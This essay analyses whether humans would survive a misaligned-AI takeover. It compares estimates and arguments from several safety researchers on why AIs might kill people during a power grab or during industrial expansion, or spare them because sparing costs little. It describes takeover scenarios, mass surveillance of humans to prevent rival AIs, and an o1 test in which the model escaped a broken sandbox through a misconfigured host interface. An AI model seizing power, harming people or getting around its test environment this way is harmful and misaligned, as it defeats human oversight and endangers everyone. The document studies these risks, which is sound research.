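# Would Humans Survive an AI Takeover? Slight Care, Acausal Trade and Conflict

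## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power on Earth against their developers' intentions. Most writers on the subject ask how likely this is and how to prevent it. A smaller group, writing largely in forum posts and comments, asks whether the AIs would then kill everyone or leave some or all people alive.

The debate about AI and extinction reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. These fears concern future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)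 cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but notes that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

An estimate of extinction from takeover is really two estimates multiplied together:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given a takeover)

A 10% chance that an AI takeover kills everyone could come from a 10% chance of a takeover that always kills everyone, or from a 40% chance of a takeover that kills everyone one time in four. Of two people with these beliefs, only the second thinks humans could end up alive under the rule of machines, and puts the chance of that at 30%. The survival question concerns only the chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens.

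It also needs a finer scale than "doom" and "no doom". People could lose all say over the future but go on living, roughly as most animals now live at human discretion. Or most of them could die while the species continued. According to an article in Scientific American, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, though the article still counts pandemics as a plausible extinction threat. Because mass death and extinction can differ this much, participants in the debate use two measures, the chance of extinction and the expected fatalities, meaning the average share of people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Expected fatalities are 25% both if a quarter of humanity is certain to die and if there is a one-in-four chance that everyone dies and otherwise nobody does.

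Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the answer matters much in practice. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Redwood published in September 2025, contains the most careful definitions available. It opens with the remark that someone who moved from expecting 90% of people to die to expecting 25% should probably not act very differently. Humans would have lost control of the future either way, and he expects that future to be much worse as a result.

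### Takeover, death and extinction

The question concerns misaligned AIs, whose goals diverge from those their makers intended. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a chatbot that flatters its users is mildly misaligned. Greenblatt uses the word only for AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and aren't controlled by any other group of humans. Under this definition, a general who used obedient AI soldiers to seize a country would have carried out a human coup rather than an AI takeover.

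He defines a takeover as such AIs seizing effectively all the power held by civilisations that began on Earth. He excludes worlds where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable part of the power, and worlds where the AIs acquired their power by paying or trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals.

That second exclusion can rule out a range of futures that Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, calls peaceful human disempowerment. In these futures, humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority to AIs, but without major violence or catastrophe, much as landowning aristocrats lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution while many stayed rich. He would not call it peaceful if the AIs stole human wealth or heated the atmosphere until people died. If the AIs gained their power by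 honest trade, they have not taken over in Greenblatt's sense, however little influence humans have left.

Death is hard to define here because a very capable AI could change people in unusual ways. It could scan a person's brain and run the result as a program, which is called uploading, or it could rewrite someone's personality and leave the body alone. Greenblatt counts a personality change as death if the person did not give informed consent and either would consider the change about as bad as dying or becomes an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. He counts uploading as death only if the person did not consent and would still object on reflection, including to what happened to them after the upload.

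Suppose AIs scan every living person without asking, destroy the bodies, and run the copies in a pleasant simulated town. By a biological standard, everyone has died. By Greenblatt's standard, the death toll depends on what the copies would think after reflection. Nobody has died if all of them would accept what happened, but a third of humanity has if a third of them never would. A critic who requires informed consent beforehand would count everyone as dead. A forecaster could therefore honestly report, for the same physical events, that humanity survived or that it perished, depending on the standard used.

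Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised further hard cases. One pointed out that an AI could keep uploads paused in case it someday met a buyer for them, and that a person in this state is as good as dead. Someone conceded in reply that uploads nobody ever restarts count as deaths, but argued that running at least some of them would take so few resources that any motive would probably be enough. Another participant said an AI could manufacture consent by manoeuvring people into a choice between dying, living poorly in a shelter, and living a thousand times better as an upload. Most would choose to be uploaded, but it is not obvious that this would be real consent. Someone else expected many people, especially religious people, to find uploading more frightening than an ordinary death.

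How much the definition of extinction matters is unclear. Greenblatt wrote in the thread that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much, since keeping people physically alive takes an AI only slightly more resources. In another comment he revised some of his estimates and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction accounted for a good part of the change. The second remark seems more telling, and it is a reason to check the definition used for any published figure.

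Extinction in Greenblatt's notes means that every human in the universe is dead, in the sense of death just given, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If humans make an informed decision to die out, or to turn themselves into something quite inhuman, he does not call it extinction. Nor does it count as survival if the AI later creates or simulates new humans with no real connection to those who lived before. (He also sets aside the possibility that the world is a simulation, and asks only what would happen if events ran their course.)

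The 300-year window is longer than any human life, so the definition of extinction covers slow endings as well as massacres. An AI that sterilised everyone and otherwise left them in peace might kill none of the existing people (the humans alive when the takeover happens), but it would still have caused extinction once the last of them died of old age. An AI that kept a human reserve for four centuries and then closed it would not have caused extinction on this definition, because the window would already have passed. Greenblatt also notes that people might stay alive in conditions as bad as death or worse.

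### Minds, goals and rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any goal. This claim, which he formalised as the orthogonality thesis, is the standard reply to the hope that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to see that killing people is wrong. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A mind could have that skill to a superhuman degree and want only to calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He adds that even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, an AI might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

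The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals an AI built by a particular company with particular methods will have. Bostrom notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected to careless uses of the idea on the grounds that developers do not pick minds at random from the space of possible minds, so the strangeness of most possible minds is little evidence about the AIs they will produce. If the thesis is right, though, an AI's intelligence alone gives people no protection.

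The answer also depends on how strong the AI is and whether other AIs exist. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that no human or rival AI could resist. An AI with this advantage can choose how to treat people without considering what they might do to it, as a weaker AI would have to. If a single AI uses its advantage to establish lasting control, it creates what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can block any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of the world.

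Several AIs might instead share power or compete for it. If they coordinate well, humans may be in much the same position as under one AI. If they compete, an AI that would otherwise gladly leave room for people may have to give up a substantial part of its resources to do so, because its rivals are expanding as fast as they can. With more competing AIs, there is also a greater chance that one of them would gain from killing large numbers of people.

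### How a takeover could kill

Bostrom notes in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources. These two points correspond to the first two of the three causes of death Greenblatt distinguishes.

The first is the fight for power. Killing many people, or everyone, could help an AI win power, or keep power that is not yet complete. Greenblatt also counts deaths from failed attempts along the way in this category, such as those from a pandemic released by a rogue AI that then loses.

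The second is industrial expansion, the rapid growth of factories, energy use and space launches after the AIs have won. Bostrom's paper explains why many different goals would lead to it. Matter and energy are useful for nearly any project, and once an AI can build self-replicating spacecraft, a single successful launch could give it access to a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it. On Earth, this growth might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for material, and people would die as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks this would wipe out humanity by default if the AIs held full power and had no reason to prevent it.

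In the third case, the AI actively wants to kill people or to change them so much that it amounts to death. Training data is full of information about humans, so an AI might come out of training with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely but not negligible.

The causes need separate treatment because different things would stop them. Saving people from industrial expansion might only require moving them into shelters and accepting a short delay, and a very small motive could be enough for an AI to do that. But the same motive would hardly restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win.

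Whether a small loss of resources is small enough for the AI to accept depends on how it values resources. With linear returns, each additional unit is worth as much as the last, while with diminishing returns it is worth less. Diminishing returns are usually modeled with a logarithm, which *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates with money. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

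Let W be the total resources the AI expects to control, f the fraction it would lose by sparing people, and h the fixed value it places on their being alive. A linear AI loses fW in value by sparing people, so it spares them only if h is greater than fW. A logarithmic AI loses ln W − ln(W(1 − f)), which equals −ln(1 − f) and is very nearly f when f is tiny. This loss doesn't depend on W, so it stays the same however large the universe turns out to be. If the AI expects to control a billion galaxies and f is one billionth, a linear AI must value existing people more than an entire galaxy to spare them, while a logarithmic AI need only value them more than about a billionth of a unit of utility.

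### The main answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a takeover by superintelligent AI would kill everyone, or nearly everyone. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the book's website, they also deny that such an AI would honour deals it had made with humans while it was weak. Greenblatt guesses that about half of existing people would die, with a substantial chance of extinction. He thinks people could survive because the AI might care about them slightly or because outside parties might compensate it for keeping them alive. Barnett expects the incentives that humans create to determine the outcome. AIs treated as property would have reason to fight, but they could find it rational to settle peacefully if they had legal freedoms and a lawful way to pursue their goals. *What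 would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to reach a similar conclusion, that misaligned AI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. This optimism rests partly on the expectation that no takeover in Greenblatt's sense would occur, so a low estimate of deaths based on it is not directly comparable to his.

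## The view that an AI takeover kills everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a takeover by superintelligent AI to leave no survivors. They expect the AI to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them, and to have other uses for the things people need to live. The clearest step-by-step version of the argument is Soares's blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which he presents as restating old and fairly obvious points. Yudkowsky defended one step of it at length in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

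Both were writing for people who suspect that an AI with a whole universe available would leave Earth alone. The hosts of the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky in a follow-up Q&A why an AI couldn't blast off and go somewhere more interesting. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared the deaths he expects to those of ants under a skyscraper. The builders have nothing against the ants, which die as a side effect of the construction.

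### Energy and sunlight

Soares first argues that an AI could use living things as fuel, just as animals eat plants and one another for energy. He recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The extra energy would let the AI think, design machines or launch probes a little sooner. An earlier start would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of range.

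One objection is that there is far more energy elsewhere. If the ten-to-one figure is right, burning everything alive on Earth would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Soares answers that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that an indifferent AI will take the biosphere as long as it contains more energy than it takes to collect.

Taking the Sun would kill people even if the AI never touched them. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, which makes it the obvious source of material and power. An AI could surround it with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take it apart. Soares says that Earth would then freeze. Yudkowsky instead describes sunlight being turned into infrared, which would still carry some heat to Earth but would be useless to plants, so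 people would starve if they didn't freeze.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares about how likely this outcome is, commented under the post that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would probably wreck Earth's climate before any Dyson sphere mattered. He therefore also thinks expansion at full speed would kill a lot of people, but he and Soares disagree about whether an AI would have any reason to limit its expansion.

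### Why the AI would not settle for less

The argument depends on an AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is an assumption, since superintelligences might each use only a few gigawatts. His first reason for doubting that they would stop there is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, some other company would continue. An AI with modest aims therefore wouldn't protect people from a more ambitious one built later.

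His second reason is that training an AI to solve hard problems also makes it tenacious. His example is a security test of o1, OpenAI's latest model at the time. o1 had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug in the test setup kept the software from starting. The model searched the network and found a badly configured control interface on the machine hosting the test. It used this to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky thinks the training that taught o1 to notice errors and try other routes also taught it to do this. He compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything. Someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two when a win is certain, but it would be more complicated.

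These examples are better evidence of persistence than of a desire for unlimited resources. The o1 test had a definite end, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model wanted more computers once it had the text. Yudkowsky's more technical arguments address that desire more directly. An AI that is content with a good-enough result might get it by building a successor that is never content. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, ninety-nine might be easy to satisfy, but the AI would still seek all of the Sun's energy if more energy could always better satisfy the last one.

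Soares made a similar point when the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, observed that people often decide they have had enough. Soares replied that people who have had enough of their careers usually turn to something else, such as their families, rather than lie in a dark room for the rest of their lives. He added that most people who seem to lack ambition have never had the chance to reshape the world, and that many of them would have wishes if a genie turned up.

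### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay is a reply to effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He says they commonly claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In response, he compares such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a hole in the shell for Earth's sunlight by giving up about 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy income. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18, which he won't send you even though he can easily afford to.

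The figures are right. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. Earth therefore receives r²/4d² of the Sun's light. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, this is about 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of $170 billion is a little over $77.

Commenters thought Arnault was a poor example. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put his giving at around $100 million, about 1.3 million times the $77 Yudkowsky mentions. Someone else observed that Arnault can't give $77 to everybody, because that would cost about $600 billion, several times what he owns, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Another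 commenter wrote that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply in a long clarification. He accepts that Arnault may have done some good, and claims only that Arnault will not spend even small sums on a goal he has no interest in. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion, and there are far more possible causes than that. The objections all assume that Arnault has some goodwill towards strangers, but the e/acc argument was supposed to work without any. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did have goodwill towards people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

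The Arnault comparison does refute the claim Yudkowsky was arguing against. Even if keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, that is a reason to do it only if the AI wants them to live at all. The comparison doesn't show whether an AI would want this, so readers who already suspect that it might, slightly, have no reason to change their minds.

### Cows, horses and trade

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not accept anything people could offer in exchange for their sunlight, because it could get the same thing with fewer resources. He compares the offer to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he can buy one for much less elsewhere.

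David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to be more hopeful. It implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

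The law compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries survive and keep what they own. It therefore cannot show that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by seizing its land. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who arrived in the Americas could trade with the people there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on. People could likewise pay for Earth's sunlight only if they made something with it that the AI valued more than what it could make with that sunlight itself, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

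Soares responds to the objection that humans don't kill all the cows by pointing out that the horse population fell dramatically once there were cars. He argues that cows have been safer because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. People are trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, the cow population may collapse too. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into something more useful to it, such as a better trading partner or a drone that doesn't ask for payment. According to a course page at Bucknell University, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar argument about chickens and adds that an AI would want automated infrastructure, because humans could switch off anything they ran.

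Soares says there are still plenty of horses because some people like having them around. He accepts that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy anything it could make out of them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

Much of this depends on how capable the AI is. While it still needs people to run mines and power stations, it has a reason to keep some of them alive. One commenter under Soares's post doubted that the extremely efficient nanotechnology needed to take people apart for their atoms will ever be possible. Another objected that Soares writes as if a single AI would be in charge. Someone replied that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. That seems right if all of them are indifferent to people, but the more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least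 one isn't.

### The danger of a second superintelligence

Soares also gives a reason for an AI to kill humans that would apply even if Earth contained nothing worth taking. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves do not. The AI could design everything it builds to withstand a future rival, or it could watch all humans closely enough to catch any attempt to build one, even as they tried to evade the surveillance. Soares thinks killing these "clever antagonists" would be easier than either.

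Christiano finds this plausible for a weak AI but considers it negligible for a very powerful one. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, added that several superintelligent police officers for every human would need little energy compared with keeping that human alive. The same machines could look after the place where the humans lived.

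If they are right, a dominant AI would gain very little by killing everyone. A completely indifferent AI would do it anyway, because it would have no reason to forgo even a tiny gain. But if an AI had some small reason to let people live, the danger of a rival would give it almost no further reason to kill them. That danger matters more early in a takeover, when a second superintelligence might win and the first may not yet be able to guard eight billion people.

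### An argument about complete indifference

After critics objected, Soares added a sentence at the top of his post saying it is about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" and to sentient life more generally. He acknowledged that the post's argument isn't enough to show that everyone will probably die, because that also requires the AI not to care about people at all. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 5* makes two separate central points: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. The post defends only the first. On the second, Soares says briefly that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

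This makes it possible to accept the whole argument and still expect people to survive. Let c be the chance that the AI has a strong enough motive to spare people, and k the chance that everyone dies anyway even though it has one, for instance in the fighting. If an indifferent AI always kills everyone, then

P(extinction, given a takeover) = (1 − c) + ck

If k is zero, someone who puts c at 5% should expect extinction 95% of the time, and someone who puts it at 60% should expect it 40% of the time, even though they agree about everything in the sections above. Soares thought that Christiano accepted the argument about indifference, although Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover closer to 50% than to 99%. They mainly disagree about c, and that disagreement is largely about how little an AI would have to give up to let people live.

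Soares also allows that people might survive in some strange form. He thinks it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He doesn't claim to be highly confident that humanity won't get a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid converted into a computer, or even around a star of its own. He says he hasn't tried hard to work out which of these is more likely, because he cares mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

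### Whether "everyone dies" misleads people

Shulman thought this made the public message a problem. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that people will almost certainly all be killed, and many listeners took Soares to be saying the same. Shulman wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, telling them it is would be deceptive rhetoric that frightens them into supporting a cause they might otherwise care less about. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. He argued that because the claim is so convenient for people with Soares's priorities, it is especially important that they believe it for good reasons.

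Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He had given the matter only limited thought, but he saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't pass through something he would clearly call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. He compared rescue by aliens or simulators to an afterlife, which most people say they believe in but don't mention when they warn their friends about lethal dangers. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

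Shulman accepted the clarification and said his remaining objections were about substance. He had in mind a future in which humans get a small share of the resources but aren't necessarily stuck on one planet or with old technology. He thought Soares had overlooked reasons for an AI to keep people alive even if it didn't care about them, such as their value for trade and science, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react.

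In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, published later on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life but leave them paralysed. But they also call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, so the qualification is small. Their bluntness is partly tactical. According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes that the public is tired of hedged statements and might respond to a clear one, while more cautious campaigners think that moderation works better. The reviewer believes that both sides are sincere and that each happens to think its own view makes better publicity.

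Some readers did get the impression that worried Shulman. One commenter under Soares's post had assumed that extinction made up more than 90% of the possible outcomes of unaligned AI, was surprised that people in the field disagreed, and no longer knew what "P(doom)" was meant to measure. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay warned that if Yudkowsky avoids the best counterarguments because he doesn't trust the public to think about them properly, careful readers will give less weight to everything else he says.

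The charge of deception seems too strong, since Soares and Yudkowsky evidently believe what they say. Shulman's complaint is more convincing as a criticism of their confidence. In 2023 Soares defended the claim that death was nearly certain in a post that deliberately left out the premise it most depended on, and he admitted that he hadn't thought in depth about how people might survive. The book's website does argue for that premise. It answers the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters", arguing that an AI with slight concern for people would probably alter them to suit its other preferences.

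## The view that humans may survive because sparing them costs little

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt agree with Soares that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them. They disagree with him about how likely an AI is to have such a motive, and they think a very weak one could be enough to save people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano told Soares that he should estimate how much an AI would gain from killing everyone. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He argued that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference about people would determine what the AI did.

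An AI could have a faint preference for people to live or for them to die. Either would take few resources to satisfy, so the small amount needed to spare people doesn't by itself favour survival. It only makes the AI's attitude to people matter more than the value of their land, sunlight or bodies.

### Why the main cost is delay

Keeping people alive seems to require the AI to give up a planet and some sunlight, both negligible on a cosmic scale. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the region anyone starting from Earth could still affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Earth's sunlight is less than one part in 10²⁹ of what those stars give off. Greenblatt says that giving people a whole star, a few decades after the takeover, would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. Ord's estimate supports him, since even at the low end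 one star is only a tenth of that fraction.

Delay would be a greater loss, because the accelerating expansion of space carries a few more galaxies out of reach every year, even for light, and an AI that launches its probes a year late loses them for good. Protecting people could delay the launch because the AI's first factories and power stations would probably be on Earth, and expanding them as fast as possible would make the planet unlivable.

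One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suspected that this delay could be large, because the AI might have to choose between expanding from Earth at full speed and starting more slowly on the Moon and then Mercury. Greenblatt replied that the AI could build at full speed on Earth until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move everyone into them, pausing if the environment became deadly before they were inside. It could then finish expanding around them. The AI would lose only the time it took to build the shelters and move people in, which he thought was probably less than a month.

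Christiano also guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He adds that the view of AI progress he associates with Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would suggest a delay of hours or days. He doesn't explain why, but an AI whose technology improved that fast would presumably need Earth's surface only briefly. If so, the more suddenly AI becomes powerful, the less sparing people would delay it after a takeover.

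### The price of a month

Ord calls the region that anyone on Earth can still influence the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies. On a scale that leaves out the stretching of space, its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

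3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that delays its expansion by a year loses one part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies it could reach, or about three galaxies. Ord rounds this fraction to one part in 5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. An AI could wait 50 million years before it lost 1%.

The speed of the AI's probes hardly affects these proportions. Slower probes reach far fewer galaxies, but according to Ord, a given delay puts about the same share of them out of reach at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

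The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the expansion. Ord says measurements fit this model but can't yet exclude the alternatives. If the expansion isn't accelerating, there may be no limit to how many galaxies the AI could eventually reach, and a delay would put none of them permanently out of range. If dark energy is stronger than the standard model assumes, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, which would leave the AI less time.

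Another civilisation could also take territory while the AI waited. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have conquered Earth by now. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million by waiting a year, which is about fifty times Ord's figure. He doesn't show his working, and the limit may be slightly too low. If rivals surrounded the AI at that distance and it lost one light year on every side for each year it waited, the formula above would give a loss of one part in 33 million. The AI would therefore lose between about one and three billionths by waiting a month.

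In these estimates, every day spent protecting people is a day the AI would otherwise have used. Matolcsi doubts this. An AI about to send probes to distant galaxies, where it might lose control of them, would be wise to first make sure they would keep its goals. If working that out took a long time anyway, the AI might lose little by leaving people alone and putting its industry on Mars. Ord similarly thinks human civilisation should wait a year if that would raise its chance of a successful launch by even one part in five billion.

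### What each kind of survival costs

How much an AI would give up by sparing humans also depends on what it is trying to save. Greenblatt distinguishes three options: preserving Earth by avoiding catastrophic environmental damage, keeping people in shelters on a ruined planet, and keeping people only as uploads. Preserving Earth would delay the AI because more of the growth would have to happen in space, but he thinks the delay would be less than three years and probably less than one. He estimates that keeping people as uploads would take about one trillionth of resources, which corresponds to a delay of two days. The table applies Ord's rate of loss to these estimates and assumes a world income of $100 trillion a year.

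| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Same share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, at the upper estimate | 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion | about 10 | $55,000 |
| Earth, more probably | under 1 year | under 1 in 5.5 billion | up to 3 | up to $18,000 |
| People in shelters | under 1 month | under 1 in 66 billion | up to a quarter | up to $1,500 |
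| Uploads only | about 2 days | 1 in a trillion | about a sixtieth | $100 |

The figure for uploads is the least certain. In the comments, Greenblatt said that sheltering people and scanning them seemed to involve similar delays, since the AI would have to round everyone up in either case. If that is right, uploading people wouldn't save the AI much compared with keeping their bodies alive, and an AI with any reason to respect people's wishes would gain little by scanning them against their will.

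The difference between keeping humans in shelters and leaving Earth intact is more troubling, because an AI with only a very small motive to spare humans might do just the first. Greenblatt says that such an AI could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. One of his commenters noted that an AI that also cared about whales and chimpanzees would have a much bigger task, because it would have to untangle whole ecosystems. If it kept them by preserving Earth, it would still give up less than a billionth of its resources, on Greenblatt's numbers.

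### A hundred dollars a year

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano argues that people would spend much more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment, not killing strangers they mostly don't care about, helping aliens, and even treating fictional characters well or respecting famous gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suggests that if humans would spend $100 a year on almost any goal, it would be strange to feel certain that an AI wouldn't spend the same share of its resources on the civilisation that created it.

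The comparison makes the price easy to grasp, and it still works if the price is $1,500 or $18,000. But humanity is eight billion people with different interests, so a cause that needs $100 only has to appeal to one of them. A single AI, or many copies with the same goals, might not have such varied interests.

A commenter under Matolcsi's essay gave another reason why human spending might be a poor guide. People have diminishing returns on money, partly because they spend most of it as a means to other things and use up the best opportunities first. Future agents would not have diminishing returns if they spent resources directly on what they ultimately valued and more of it was always equally good. The commenter was discussing whether future humans would use resources to save people elsewhere, but the point applies just as well to an AI. A hundred-millionth of its resources would be a much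 bigger sacrifice for such an agent than the same share of a salary is for a person today.

### Peaches and apples

The most direct objection to the argument came from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, who said it was a fallacy to assume that an agent that cares slightly about something will spend a slight percentage of its resources on it. Suppose someone values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. They will buy peaches every time rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If they also want variety, they still may not buy apples if there are enough other fruits they like better. In the same way, an AI might slightly like the idea of a preserved Earth and never choose it, because it could always use the same resources for something it liked better.

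On this view, a small motive to spare humans is enough only if the AI has some extra feature, such as diminishing returns on its other goals. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI between about 15 billion and 1.5 trillion stars. To accept the delay, an AI with linear returns would have to value each person alive at somewhere between two and 190 stars, which takes a stronger motive than preferring a world with people to one without them.

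Another commenter made this point in terms of computing power. They expected most AIs to prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, because humans are so central to the training data. But keeping people alive would take matter that an AI could use for something else. The commenter took 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram as a plausible lower limit on what advanced computers could achieve, and assumed that an 80-kilogram person needs a hundred times their weight in supporting material to live in minimal comfort. Keeping that person alive for one second would then mean forgoing about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equated with three billion years of work by every computer that now exists.

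Any other 8,000 kilograms of matter would give an equally startling number. Supporting eight billion people in this way would take about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms, or roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. An AI would mind giving that up only if it judged the loss by its absolute size, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

The first commenter also offered a toy model in which an AI chooses what to replace galaxies with. It picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with how much it values that option. Even a weak preference for preserving Earth would give it some chance of doing so if that took a single move. If it took many steps, the AI would have many chances to change its mind. With a one-in-ten chance of sticking to the plan at each step, it would complete ten steps only once in ten billion tries. The model is a useful warning against relying on an AI's quick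 answer about what it would do. It is less convincing as a picture of a powerful AI, because a system that kept abandoning its plans would probably not have taken over the world.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt answered that by an extremely small amount of motivation he meant caring enough to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something. He said he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He called the attitude in the fruit example a "slight preference" instead. He agreed that an AI could prefer to keep Earth and still give it up to gain galaxies, but he wouldn't call that caring enough to spend a billionth of its resources.

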